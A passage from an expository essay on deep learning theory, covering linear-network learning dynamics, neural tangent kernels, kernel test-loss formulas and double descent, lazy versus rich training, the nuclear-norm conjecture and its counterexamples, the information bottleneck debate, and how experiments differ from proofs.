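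τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st/τ)).

The curve is S-shaped, with growth that is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. The component reaches half its strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1). From u₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 4 reaches half strength at about 1.04τ and one with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one is still below 1 per cent of its final strength.

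The second layer causes this ordering. In a network with a single matrix, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and both components, starting from zero, would reach half strength at 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. They trained linear networks from small random weights, which are not aligned, and also trained networks with a nonlinear tanh function in the hidden layer. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although the nonlinearity and competition between components delayed learning. They warn that the agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the problem.

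The order of learning can affect test loss. Suppose the component with s = 4 is real and the one with s = 1 comes entirely from errors in the training labels. At t = 2τ, the network has learned over 99.9 per cent of the real component and 5 per cent of the false one. By t = 6τ, it has learned 99 per cent of the false one. Stopping early would therefore lower test loss, provided the errors produce weaker components than the real patterns do.

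However, whitening requires at least as many examples as input dimensions, and then only one linear function minimises the training loss. The solution describes how training reaches that function. It does not address how training selects one of the many functions that fit the data in an overparameterised network, which is the main puzzle about such networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

Kernel regression does include that choice. Suppose training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀. The network's output is then approximately

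f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient is now that of the output rather than the loss. This is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

Suppose the score of a training mango x′ is too low by 0.5. A gradient step on that mango moves the weights by η × 0.5 × ∇f(x′; θ₀). The score of any other mango x then rises by η × 0.5 × K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

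K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting the network on one input changes its output on another. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under a common scaling of the weights, K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

Training with a constant kernel is a linear problem. If the network's initial output is zero, small steps on the squared error lead to

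f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with one coefficient for each training example. For the twenty mangoes, twenty linear equations fix the coefficients. This is kernel regression. Adding a constant r, called the ridge, to each K(xᵢ, xᵢ) in those equations penalises complicated functions, so the result no longer fits the labels exactly.

### A formula for the test loss

Every kernel has eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … on a given data distribution. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives μᵢφᵢ(x), where μᵢ is the eigenvalue. Any target function that the kernel can express is a sum of terms vᵢφᵢ(x) with coefficients vᵢ. Gradient descent learns the terms with large eigenvalues fastest, much as the linear network learns strong components first.

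Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average test loss after training on n examples. It is easiest to read in the form given by Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. Each eigenfunction has a learnability between 0 and 1,

ℓᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ),

and the number κ is the solution of Σℓᵢ + r/κ = n. Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above κ are almost fully learned, and those far below it hardly at all. More examples lower κ. If the labels contain random noise of variance σ², the predicted test loss is

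(Σ(1 − ℓᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²) / (1 − Σℓᵢ²/n).

The numerator adds up the parts of the target that the kernel has not learned, plus the noise. The denominator accounts for overfitting. With r = 0 the learnabilities add up to exactly n, the number of examples, so a higher learnability for one eigenfunction means a lower total for the others. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this conservation law, but they derived the whole formula by assuming, without proof, that replacing the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables would not change the test loss. Canatar and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is also not rigorous.

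The formula has no constants to fit, but it requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients. For images, both groups estimated these from a large labelled sample, so the formula does not forecast performance from a small training set alone. Given the estimates, it predicts how test loss falls with n.

Canatar and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s in one MNIST task and 8s from 9s in another. Over 50 trials, the measured losses closely followed the predicted curves. The eigenvalues were similar for the two tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lay in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, so the loss fell faster on that task. The predictions matched equally well for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

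These were tests of kernel regression. Canatar and colleagues also trained an actual network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 inputs. It followed the formula until the number of examples was large enough for its finite width to matter. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial tasks and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found good agreement, which in one experiment persisted down to a width of 20. They left larger datasets and convolutional kernels to later work, but noted that others had matched similar equations to kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using kernels taken from ResNets.

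### Double descent

The formula also predicts that more data can make test loss worse. Suppose a kernel has N equal eigenvalues of 1/N and no others, the squared coefficients of the target add up to 1, and there is no ridge. With n < N examples, each learnability is n/N. The numerator becomes (1 − n/N)² + σ² and the denominator 1 − n/N, so

test loss = (1 − n/N) + σ²/(1 − n/N).

The first term falls as examples arrive, but the second grows without limit as n approaches N. Beyond N, all the learnabilities are 1 and the test loss is σ²/(1 − N/n), which falls towards σ². For N = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the formula gives:

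| Training examples | Test loss without ridge | Test loss with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 68 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 10.01 | 0.37 |
| 110 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent. Near n = N, only one function in the kernel's range fits the data, and it also fits the noise, often with huge coefficients. With more examples than eigenfunctions, the noise averages out. In this model, the best ridge equals the noise variance and removes the peak.

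Most descriptions of double descent hold the data fixed and increase the number of parameters, which crosses the same threshold from the opposite direction. For kernels with unequal eigenvalues, a peak appears where the eigenvalues drop sharply near the nth one. Canatar and colleagues added noise of variance 0.5 to MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels and found the predicted peak in both cases. The peak came entirely from variance, meaning the dependence of the learned function on which examples were in the training set.

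### Lazy and rich training

The kernel formula assumes the weights barely move during training, which researchers call lazy training. In rich training, the weights move enough to change the features, which are the quantities the hidden layers compute from the input.

The two-layer linear network can train either way. Suppose a starts at 10 instead of near zero, and b starts at 0. For s = 1, training ends with b at about 0.1 and a at 10.0005. The first layer has hardly changed, and the equation for u is close to τ du/dt = 100(s − u). Every component, whatever its strength, therefore reaches half its final value at about 0.007τ, and the S-shaped curves and the order of learning disappear. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact solutions for deep linear networks across the range between the two kinds of training.

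In wide networks, whether training is lazy or changes the features depends on how one scales the output. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from m hidden units, divided by √m. To change the output by 1, each contribution must change by only 1/√m, which is 0.01 for m = 10,000. As m grows, the movement of each weight vanishes and training becomes lazy. If one divides by m instead, each contribution must change by about 1 however wide the layer is, so the features change too. So infinite width does not by itself rule out feature learning. The second scaling, extended to deep networks, is also the basis of a method for reusing learning rates from small networks in large ones.

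Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows both cases in a finite-width network. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved.

Infinitely deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, raise a similar scaling problem. Dividing each correction by the depth leads to a different limit from dividing it by the square root of the depth. Transformers trained under the two rules reach different solutions, and researchers do not yet know which limit matters more.

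### What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

The conservation law limits what lazy training can learn. Suppose the inputs are random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a purely cubic function of a single direction. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so every purely cubic function has the same learnability. There are 171,600 independent functions of this kind, so with 10,000 examples the learnability of each is at most 10,000/171,600, or about 0.06. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that test loss is at least (1 − ℓ)², where ℓ is the target's learnability. The loss here is therefore at least 0.89, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

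A hundred numbers are enough to specify the direction. If a network could turn its hidden weights towards that direction, it would then only need to fit a function of one variable. Finding the direction also takes examples, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite several proofs that networks which learn features need fewer examples than kernels on targets of this type. A kernel is fixed in advance, so part of what it can learn from a given number of examples goes to directions that turn out to be irrelevant.

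Lazy training may still describe part of how networks are trained today. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to linear in the weights. This evidence does not cover the original training, when the model acquires its features.

### Rules and facts

Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels memorise the random ones and still learn from the rest. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simplified version of this situation in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, 2026). The inputs are random Gaussian vectors. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are coin tosses, which stand for isolated facts. The learner is not told which are which. It has to apply the rule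 to new inputs and reproduce the facts it was trained on.

A linear classifier cannot do both well, but kernel regression can. In this model, only the sizes of the kernel's linear and nonlinear parts matter. Because random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, the nonlinear part is almost zero for two different inputs, but it has its full size when an input is compared with itself. The nonlinear part therefore lets the learner correct the label it gives each training example with almost no effect on new inputs. The harmless noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier worked in a similar way.

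For predictions on new inputs, the nonlinear part has the same effect as a ridge. The best total amount of regularisation is

ridge + nonlinear part = (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) × linear part.

With 10 per cent facts, the factor in brackets is 0.94. A kernel whose nonlinear part is 0.94 times its linear part needs no ridge, so it can learn the rule as well as any kernel regression and still reproduce every fact. The ratio is only 0.36 for the kernel of a network with random hidden weights and max(0, ·) units. That kernel needs a ridge to reach the same error on the rule, and the ridge makes it fail to reproduce some of the facts. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest error kernel regression can reach on the rule is 20.84 per cent, close to the 20.08 per cent of the best possible method.

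This small difference grows with more data. The best possible error falls as 1/n, but kernel regression's error falls only as 1/√n. Farné and colleagues ask whether any network can achieve the faster rate while remembering the facts. They suggest that a network with a trained first layer might, but their theory covers only fixed features, and the calculation remains an open problem.

They investigated learned features by experiment instead. They used 6,144 training images from CIFAR-10, made up of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,228 cars with random labels. They trained convolutional networks, froze the hidden layers, and refitted the last layer with ridges of every size. With random hidden layers, the ridge that best separated cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. A trained two-layer network separated cats from dogs better and reproduced more of the car labels.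 With a trained four-layer network, the best ridge for cats and dogs still reproduced every car label. The trained features thus behaved like the ideal kernel in the theory, but the experiment does not show how training produced them or whether depth was responsible.

### Models in which the features change

Other theorists have calculated feature learning directly, usually for targets that depend on a few directions in the input. In *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, Mainali (2026) analyses a model with two trainable layers by Rubin and collaborators. The model is Bayesian, meaning here that it describes the probability distribution of the weights given the data, without following any training run. Before the data are taken into account, the hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

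The calculation isolates one hidden unit and replaces the others by their average effect. The probability of the unit's weights then depends on a single number, their overlap with the direction that matters for the target. Because all the units together produce the average effect, the average assumed in the calculation must match the one that results from it. At a critical point, nonzero values of the overlap abruptly become probable, and groups of units align with the useful direction. Rubin and collaborators relate this jump to grokking, in which test performance improves suddenly long after a network has fitted its training data. An easy linear part of the target can also help the network learn a harder cubic part, which is the kind of function a fixed kernel fails to learn.

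*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies networks whose width grows with the number of inputs. It reduces the learning of each feature to a simpler problem with one feature and noise. For hidden units whose response has no linear or quadratic part, the best possible learner recovers nothing of a feature until the signal passes a threshold, then immediately recovers part of it. The derivation assumes without proof that certain sums behave like Gaussian variables, and the paper supports this assumption by the close match with experiments.

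For deep linear networks, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the test loss of an estimator with learned features on Gaussian inputs. The formula splits the loss into bias and variance, as in the kernel theory. In 2025, several groups published solutions for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. These solutions include the networks' training dynamics and how their loss falls with scale. The overview *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also describes calculations of when a finite number of training steps is enough to leave the kernel regime. Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework joins these results.

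### Assumptions and simulations

| Model | Assumptions close to practice | Assumptions far from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network (Saxe and colleagues) | Several layers of weights; gradient descent; small random weights often behave like aligned ones | No nonlinearity; whitened inputs; infinitely small steps |
| Kernel regression (Canatar and colleagues; Simon, Dickens and colleagues) | Nonlinear function of the inputs; overparameterised; real images allowed | Features do not change; squared error instead of the usual loss for classification |
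| Rules and facts (Farné and colleagues) | Data mix regularities with exceptions; overparameterised | Gaussian inputs; linear rule; fixed features |
| Bayesian two-layer network (Mainali) | Nonlinear units; both layers learn | Target depends on one direction; no training run |
| Extensive-width network (*Sharp feature-learning transitions*) | Nonlinear units; many features; width comparable to the number of inputs | Best possible inference instead of gradient descent; labels come from a network of known form |
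| Deep linear network (*Early Signatures of Feature Learning*) | Several layers; features change | No nonlinearity; Gaussian inputs |

Theorists usually check a solution by simulating the model itself. Canatar and colleagues, for example, generated 800 independent Gaussian features and a linear target, which is the case with equal eigenvalues, and the measured losses matched the formula. Such a simulation can expose mistakes in the algebra, test the unproved steps in the derivation, and show whether a result for infinitely many examples holds for a few hundred. It cannot test whether features stay fixed in a real network, because the simulated model's features are fixed by construction.

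The derivation for the linear network of Saxe and colleagues is complete, so a simulation with whitened inputs and aligned weights can test only the effect of step size. At the minimum, the sharpness of one component's loss is a² + b² = 2s. Gradient descent is unstable when the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a component with s = 4 cannot settle at this minimum if η is above 0.25, whatever the continuous solution predicts. The runs from random weights were more informative because they tested whether alignment matters, and the tanh runs tested the assumption of linearity.

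Experiments on real images test other assumptions. The eigenfunctions of real images are not Gaussian, but the formula still worked on MNIST, which supports replacing eigenfunctions by Gaussian variables. Farné and colleagues applied kernel regression to their images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, and found a conflict between rule and facts that matched the prediction only roughly. For the squared error they used, the theory predicts that a range of kernels share the same lowest test error. On the images, the lowest error depended on the kernel, and the results looked more like the theory's prediction for a different loss, a discrepancy that simulations with Gaussian inputs could not have revealed.

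## How agreement in a simple experiment differs from a proof

A proof shows that a conclusion holds whenever its assumptions hold, but not that any real network meets those assumptions. An experiment covers only the cases it includes, but a run on a real network tests a theory's derivation and assumptions together. If the measured test loss differs from the predicted one, the derivation or an assumption is wrong, and the experiment alone rarely shows which. If the two losses agree, the derivation and assumptions may all be right, or their errors may have cancelled out in those runs.

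Hoeffding's inequality, for example, holds for all independent draws, but algebra cannot show that a stallholder picks mangoes at random. Tasting a few hundred more mangoes from the same stall could reveal an error well above the bound, which would cast doubt on the assumption of random picking. The tasting could not establish the inequality for other stalls.

Simulations of an idealised model test only the mathematics, and researchers often use them in place of a proof that nobody has found yet. A conjecture about gradient descent on matrices shows how reliable such simulations are, because mathematicians later settled it.

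### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table. For example, a film service might use the ratings it has from users to predict the ones it doesn't. The known entries are the training set, and the error on the missing ones is the test loss. Infinitely many tables fit the known entries, so the problem resembles training an overparameterised network.

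Missing entries can be predicted only if the table has some structure, such as low rank. A table has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of one row, and rank r if every row is a combination of r rows but not of fewer. Searching directly for a low-rank table is hard, so statisticians often minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, instead. With enough known entries and under some technical conditions, this recovers a low-rank table exactly.

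Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, even though the loss has no term for that norm. They wrote the unknown matrix X as UUᵀ, the product of a square matrix U and its transpose, and trained U. This amounts to a two-layer linear network.

The smallest interesting case is a 2×2 matrix X = UUᵀ with rows (?, 1) and (1, ?). Because a matrix of this form has no negative eigenvalues, the product of its two diagonal entries must be at least 1, and its nuclear norm is their sum. The smallest possible sum is 2, when both entries are 1.

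Gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − u₁·u₂)² pulls each row of U towards the other. Suppose training starts with α in both diagonal entries and 0 off the diagonal. By symmetry the diagonal entries stay equal. Calling them a, and the off-diagonal entry b, very small steps give

da/dt = 2b(1 − b),  db/dt = 2a(1 − b).

It follows that a² − b² keeps its starting value α². Training ends when b = 1, so a = √(1 + α²). The missing entries are 1.41 for α = 1 and 1.005 for α = 0.1. As α shrinks to zero, they approach 1, the solution of smallest nuclear norm. Gradient descent directly on the entries of X would never have changed the diagonal, because the loss does not depend on it.

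According to the conjecture, the same happens for any set of linear measurements of X, provided that the starting matrix has full rank and shrinks towards zero, the steps are infinitely small, and training converges to a matrix that fits the data. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for starting matrices like the one above when the measurements commute, meaning that the matrices for any two measurements have the same product in either order. The effects of the separate measurements then add up, which gives a formula for the whole training path. Measurements of two entries in the same row do not commute, so the theorem leaves out almost every realistic table of ratings.

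For everything else they relied on experiments. They generated 50×50 matrices of rank 2 and took 300 random measurements of each, far fewer than the 1,275 independent entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Starting from small weights, gradient descent recovered the matrices well and came close to the smallest nuclear norm. They also used MovieLens, a real dataset of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. There the nuclear norm after training was 8,876. The minimum was 8,391, and gradient descent on the entries themselves gave 20,912.

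The most thorough experiment was a search through symmetric 3×3 matrices with four of the six independent entries known. There are 15 ways to choose the four, and trying ten values for each known entry gives 150,000 problems. Gunasekar and colleagues discarded those without a valid solution and ran the rest. With small starting weights, the largest deviation from the minimum was within numerical error. In some of the larger experiments, however, they saw a clear gap between the trained solution and the minimum. They suggested that the starting weights were not small enough, that the numerical method was inexact, or that the conjecture might need weakening.

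### The counterexamples

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, investigated when such gaps appear. They completed 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with different numbers of known entries. When many entries are known, the true matrix is both the solution of lowest rank and the one of smallest nuclear norm. Gradient descent found it, but training that favoured either property would have done so. With fewer known entries, the two solutions differ. Compared with the solution of smallest nuclear norm, those reached by gradient descent then had a larger nuclear norm, a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank) and a smaller error on the missing entries. The MovieLens result fits this pattern in hindsight, since the trained solution had a nuclear norm 6 per cent above the minimum but a lower test error, 0.263 against 0.288.

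Arora and colleagues also extended the theorem about commuting measurements to products of any number of matrices. In their experiments, though, products of three or four matrices gave lower effective rank than products of two. Depth therefore makes no difference in the special case that theorists could prove, but that result did not carry over to the other cases tested. A singular value σ of a product of N matrices grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N), multiplied by how fast the training loss falls as σ increases. For N = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives strong components the same head start as in the linear-network solution. For N = 3 the exponent is 4/3, so large singular values pull further ahead of small ones.

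*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) then used a 2×2 example to show that training can make the nuclear norm grow without limit. The example is a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where only x is unknown. The trained model is a product of two or more matrices, and the product may have negative eigenvalues. The nuclear norm of a solution is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. The rank is 2 for every x, but as x grows the second singular value shrinks roughly as 1/x, so the matrix approaches rank 1.

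The argument uses the determinant, xw − bc, where x is the unknown entry, b and c are the known entries that training should bring to 1, and w is the one it should bring to 0. Under infinitely small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant's sign cannot change. If it starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts, xw must stay larger than bc. Once b and c are close to 1, x must therefore exceed about 1/w, which is 100 when w is 0.01 and 10,000 when w is 0.0001. As the training loss falls to zero, x grows to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

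Strictly, this does not contradict the conjecture, which applies only when training converges to a finite solution. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that meets this condition, a symmetric 4×4 matrix whose essential part is a block with rows (1, 100) and (100, ?).

| Missing entry | Singular values of the block | Nuclear norm of the block | Rank |
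|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 and 99 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 and 0 | 10,001 | 1 |

In the full matrix, the rank-1 solution has a nuclear norm of 20,002, while the other solution has a nuclear norm of 400. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps and starting weights ends at the rank-1 solution, so the conjecture is false. Gunasekar and colleagues could not have found this example in their search, because all 150,000 of their problems were 3×3.

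### The account based on rank

Li and colleagues proposed a replacement that describes the path of training. Starting near zero, gradient descent first behaves as if X could only have rank 1, and fits the data as well as a rank-1 matrix can. If some error remains, it adds the direction that reduces the loss fastest and continues with rank 2, then rank 3, until it fits the data. They call this greedy low-rank learning. For 20×20 matrices of rank 3 with 30 per cent of the entries known, the path of ordinary gradient descent came closer to the greedy path as the starting weights shrank.

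The proof requires one direction to be strictly strongest at each stage, along with further technical conditions. To see why, suppose both diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are known to be 1 and the off-diagonal entry is missing. Each row of U then grows to length 1 without turning. If the rows start out perpendicular, the missing entry stays at 0 and the matrix has rank 2, although setting that entry to 1 would give rank 1. The two directions are equally strong, so the theorem does not apply. Arora and colleagues had used a similar case to rule out the idea that training minimises certain stand-ins for rank.

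Theorists have since proved parts of the rank account. Ma and Fattahi (2024) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion* that gradient descent recovers a low-rank symmetric matrix from a subset of its entries even if U has far more columns than the true rank requires. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) adds that the outcome depends on how the known entries link rows and columns. Razin's thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), extends the idea to tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions and correspond to a type of nonlinear network.

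No general theorem covers all these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) records the nuclear-norm conjecture as false in full generality and lists a low-rank bias in its place. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still presents that bias as expected by analogy with a simpler problem, and supports it with experiments on 20×20 matrices of rank 2. The rank account is better supported than the nuclear-norm conjecture was in 2017, because it passed the tests that distinguished the two, but much of the evidence for it is the same kind that misled people about the conjecture.

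### The information bottleneck

One counterexample ended the nuclear-norm debate because everyone in it could calculate the nuclear norm. The dispute over the information bottleneck has lasted much longer because the two sides also disagreed about how to measure the quantity in question.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals, on average, about another. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a trained network keep the information about the label and discard the rest of the input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported seeing this in small networks trained to sort all 4,096 12-bit strings into two classes. The layers gained information about both the input and the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv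 and Tishby argued that the randomness of SGD caused the compression, and that the compression led to good generalisation.

However, each layer's output is an exact function of the input. If all 4,096 strings produce different outputs, even if the differences are tiny, the output identifies the string and the mutual information is 12 bits throughout training. For inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite. To get a number that could fall, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each unit's output into 30 bins and treated all values in a bin as equal. Their networks used tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1.

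Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; first presented at a conference in 2018) ran the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, max(0, ·), the compression disappeared from the hidden layers. The same happened on MNIST with a different estimate of the information.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose the input is a random Gaussian number, and the unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. At moderate weights, the outputs spread over all 30 bins and can carry up to 4.9 bits about the input. At very large weights, almost every output is close enough to −1 or 1 to land in one of the two outermost bins, and the information falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow in training, so a tanh network will appear to compress. With ReLU, half the outputs are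 zero, but the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of SGD causes compression and whether compression causes generalisation. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, compressed about as much as networks trained with SGD. Linear networks could generalise without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed but generalised poorly. When part of the input was irrelevant to the label, networks did discard information about that part, but they did so while fitting the data rather than in a later phase.

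Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review site under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and showed a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Noshad and colleagues later developed another estimator and found compression in the same ReLU example.

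Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, calculated the information exactly instead of estimating it. They rounded each unit's output to one of a fixed number of values during training, which made the rounding part of the network. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. The original observation was therefore not just a product of the bins, but the critics were right that it is not general. Lorenzen and colleagues list, from Geiger's review, six studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results. One of the six that did not is by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi. It studies infinitely wide networks and is part of the dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022).

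Supporters have since given the idea a firmer mathematical basis by changing the claim. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves generalisation bounds that contain the binned information plus a penalty for wide bins, so coarser bins reduce the information term but increase the penalty. These theorems do not require a compression phase. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the quantity and finds clear compression in many networks where the standard version shows none. The redefined version is a new hypothesis, and the studies that contradicted the old one are not evidence for it.

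*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the best recent test of the link with generalisation. The networks' hidden units output only 0 or 1, so the information is finite, but estimating it still takes enough data. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, which 10,000 test images can cover. Twenty units have about a million, so nearly every image may get a pattern of its own, and the estimate then depends only on the number of images. By this standard, several earlier studies measured layers that were too wide.

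Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets and found some compression in all groups, usually a fall of at least 25 per cent from the peak. They compared the information left at the end of training with accuracy on new data, and considered the estimate reliable in 17 comparisons. Less compressed layers went with significantly higher accuracy in ten of these and with significantly lower accuracy in four, while the other three showed no clear relation. A layer can lose irrelevant information, which may help accuracy, or useful information, which hurts it, and the total amount of information does not show which kind was lost.

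Recent papers treat the question as partly open. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites studies that found compression in ReLU networks when the input contains irrelevant information, and in a large image classifier. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to language models but acknowledges evidence that generalisation does not require compression. The three claims of 2017 do not hold in general. Compression occurs in many networks, but no experiment has established that it makes them generalise.

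### Primes and spin glasses

A well-known example from number theory shows that a claim can hold in every computed case and still be false. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A good approximation is li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to 10¹², and li(x) is too high by only about 38,000. It is too high in every case anyone has computed, including all x from 2 to 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The first known region where this happens is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond any direct count.

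The difference between li(x) and π(x) is the sum of a steady excess of about √x/ln x and many waves of similar size. The waves usually partly cancel, but Littlewood showed that they sometimes line up and exceed the steady part by a factor that grows like ln ln ln x. Although ln ln ln x grows without limit, it is only about 1.3 at x = 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at x = 10³¹⁶. More computing would therefore have strengthened the false belief for every x within practical reach. The search through 3×3 matrices had a similar weakness, since a finer grid of values would have produced more agreement but never have tested a 4×4 matrix.

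In one case from physics, calculation and simulation were right long before there was a proof. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model of a disordered magnet, called a spin glass, in which every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. They solved it with the replica method, which derives a formula for n copies of the system, where n is a whole number, and then lets n go to zero. Their solution gave a lowest energy per spin of −0.798, while simulations gave about −0.76. It also gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for a system with a finite number of states.

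Giorgio Parisi kept the method but dropped the assumption that all the copies are alike. The formula he published around 1980 gives an energy of −0.763 and no negative entropy. Physicists relied on it for more than twenty years without a proof. Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that the formula bounds the true free energy from one side, and Michel Talagrand completed the proof in a paper published in 2006.

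The replica method had thus produced a wrong answer and a right one for the same model. Before there was a proof, physicists told the two apart by checking whether each implied anything impossible and by comparing precise numbers with simulations. Canatar and colleagues used the same method to derive their test-loss formula for kernel regression, so similar checks matter there. The nuclear-norm conjecture had passed fewer such tests, because low rank and small nuclear norm predicted nearly the same result in most of the early experiments.

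Talagrand's proof removed any doubt about the model, but it did not settle whether Parisi's picture holds for real magnetic alloys, where spins interact mostly with their neighbours. Physicists have long disputed that question.

### What a computer-checked proof adds

Proofs in learning theory are long, and referees can miss mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and earlier theorems. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of a standard generalisation bound. *AI4SLT* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages can differ from the true averages for many functions at once. Most proofs of uniform convergence rely on this theory.

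Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match coin tosses. One assigns a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example, picks the function whose losses agree best with the signs, and averages the agreement over many sets of tosses. Call the result R. For losses between 0 and 1, the usual bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

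test loss − training loss ≤ 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If a class can get any chosen subset of the training examples right and the others wrong, the function that best matches the random signs has a loss of 1 where the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere. On average half the signs are +1, so R is 1/2 and the bound allows a gap of at least 1 between training and test error. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to memorise random labels come close to this case. The bound is vacuous for them because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, and this remains true even if a computer has checked the proof.

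Formalisation does help in one respect, because it makes the author write out every assumption. Li and colleagues, for example, state in the main text that the greedy description holds "generically", and leave the exact conditions to an appendix. In Lean, they would have to include those conditions in the formal statement. Anyone using the replica method, or replacing eigenfunctions with Gaussian variables in the kernel formula, would likewise have to prove these steps or list them as assumptions.

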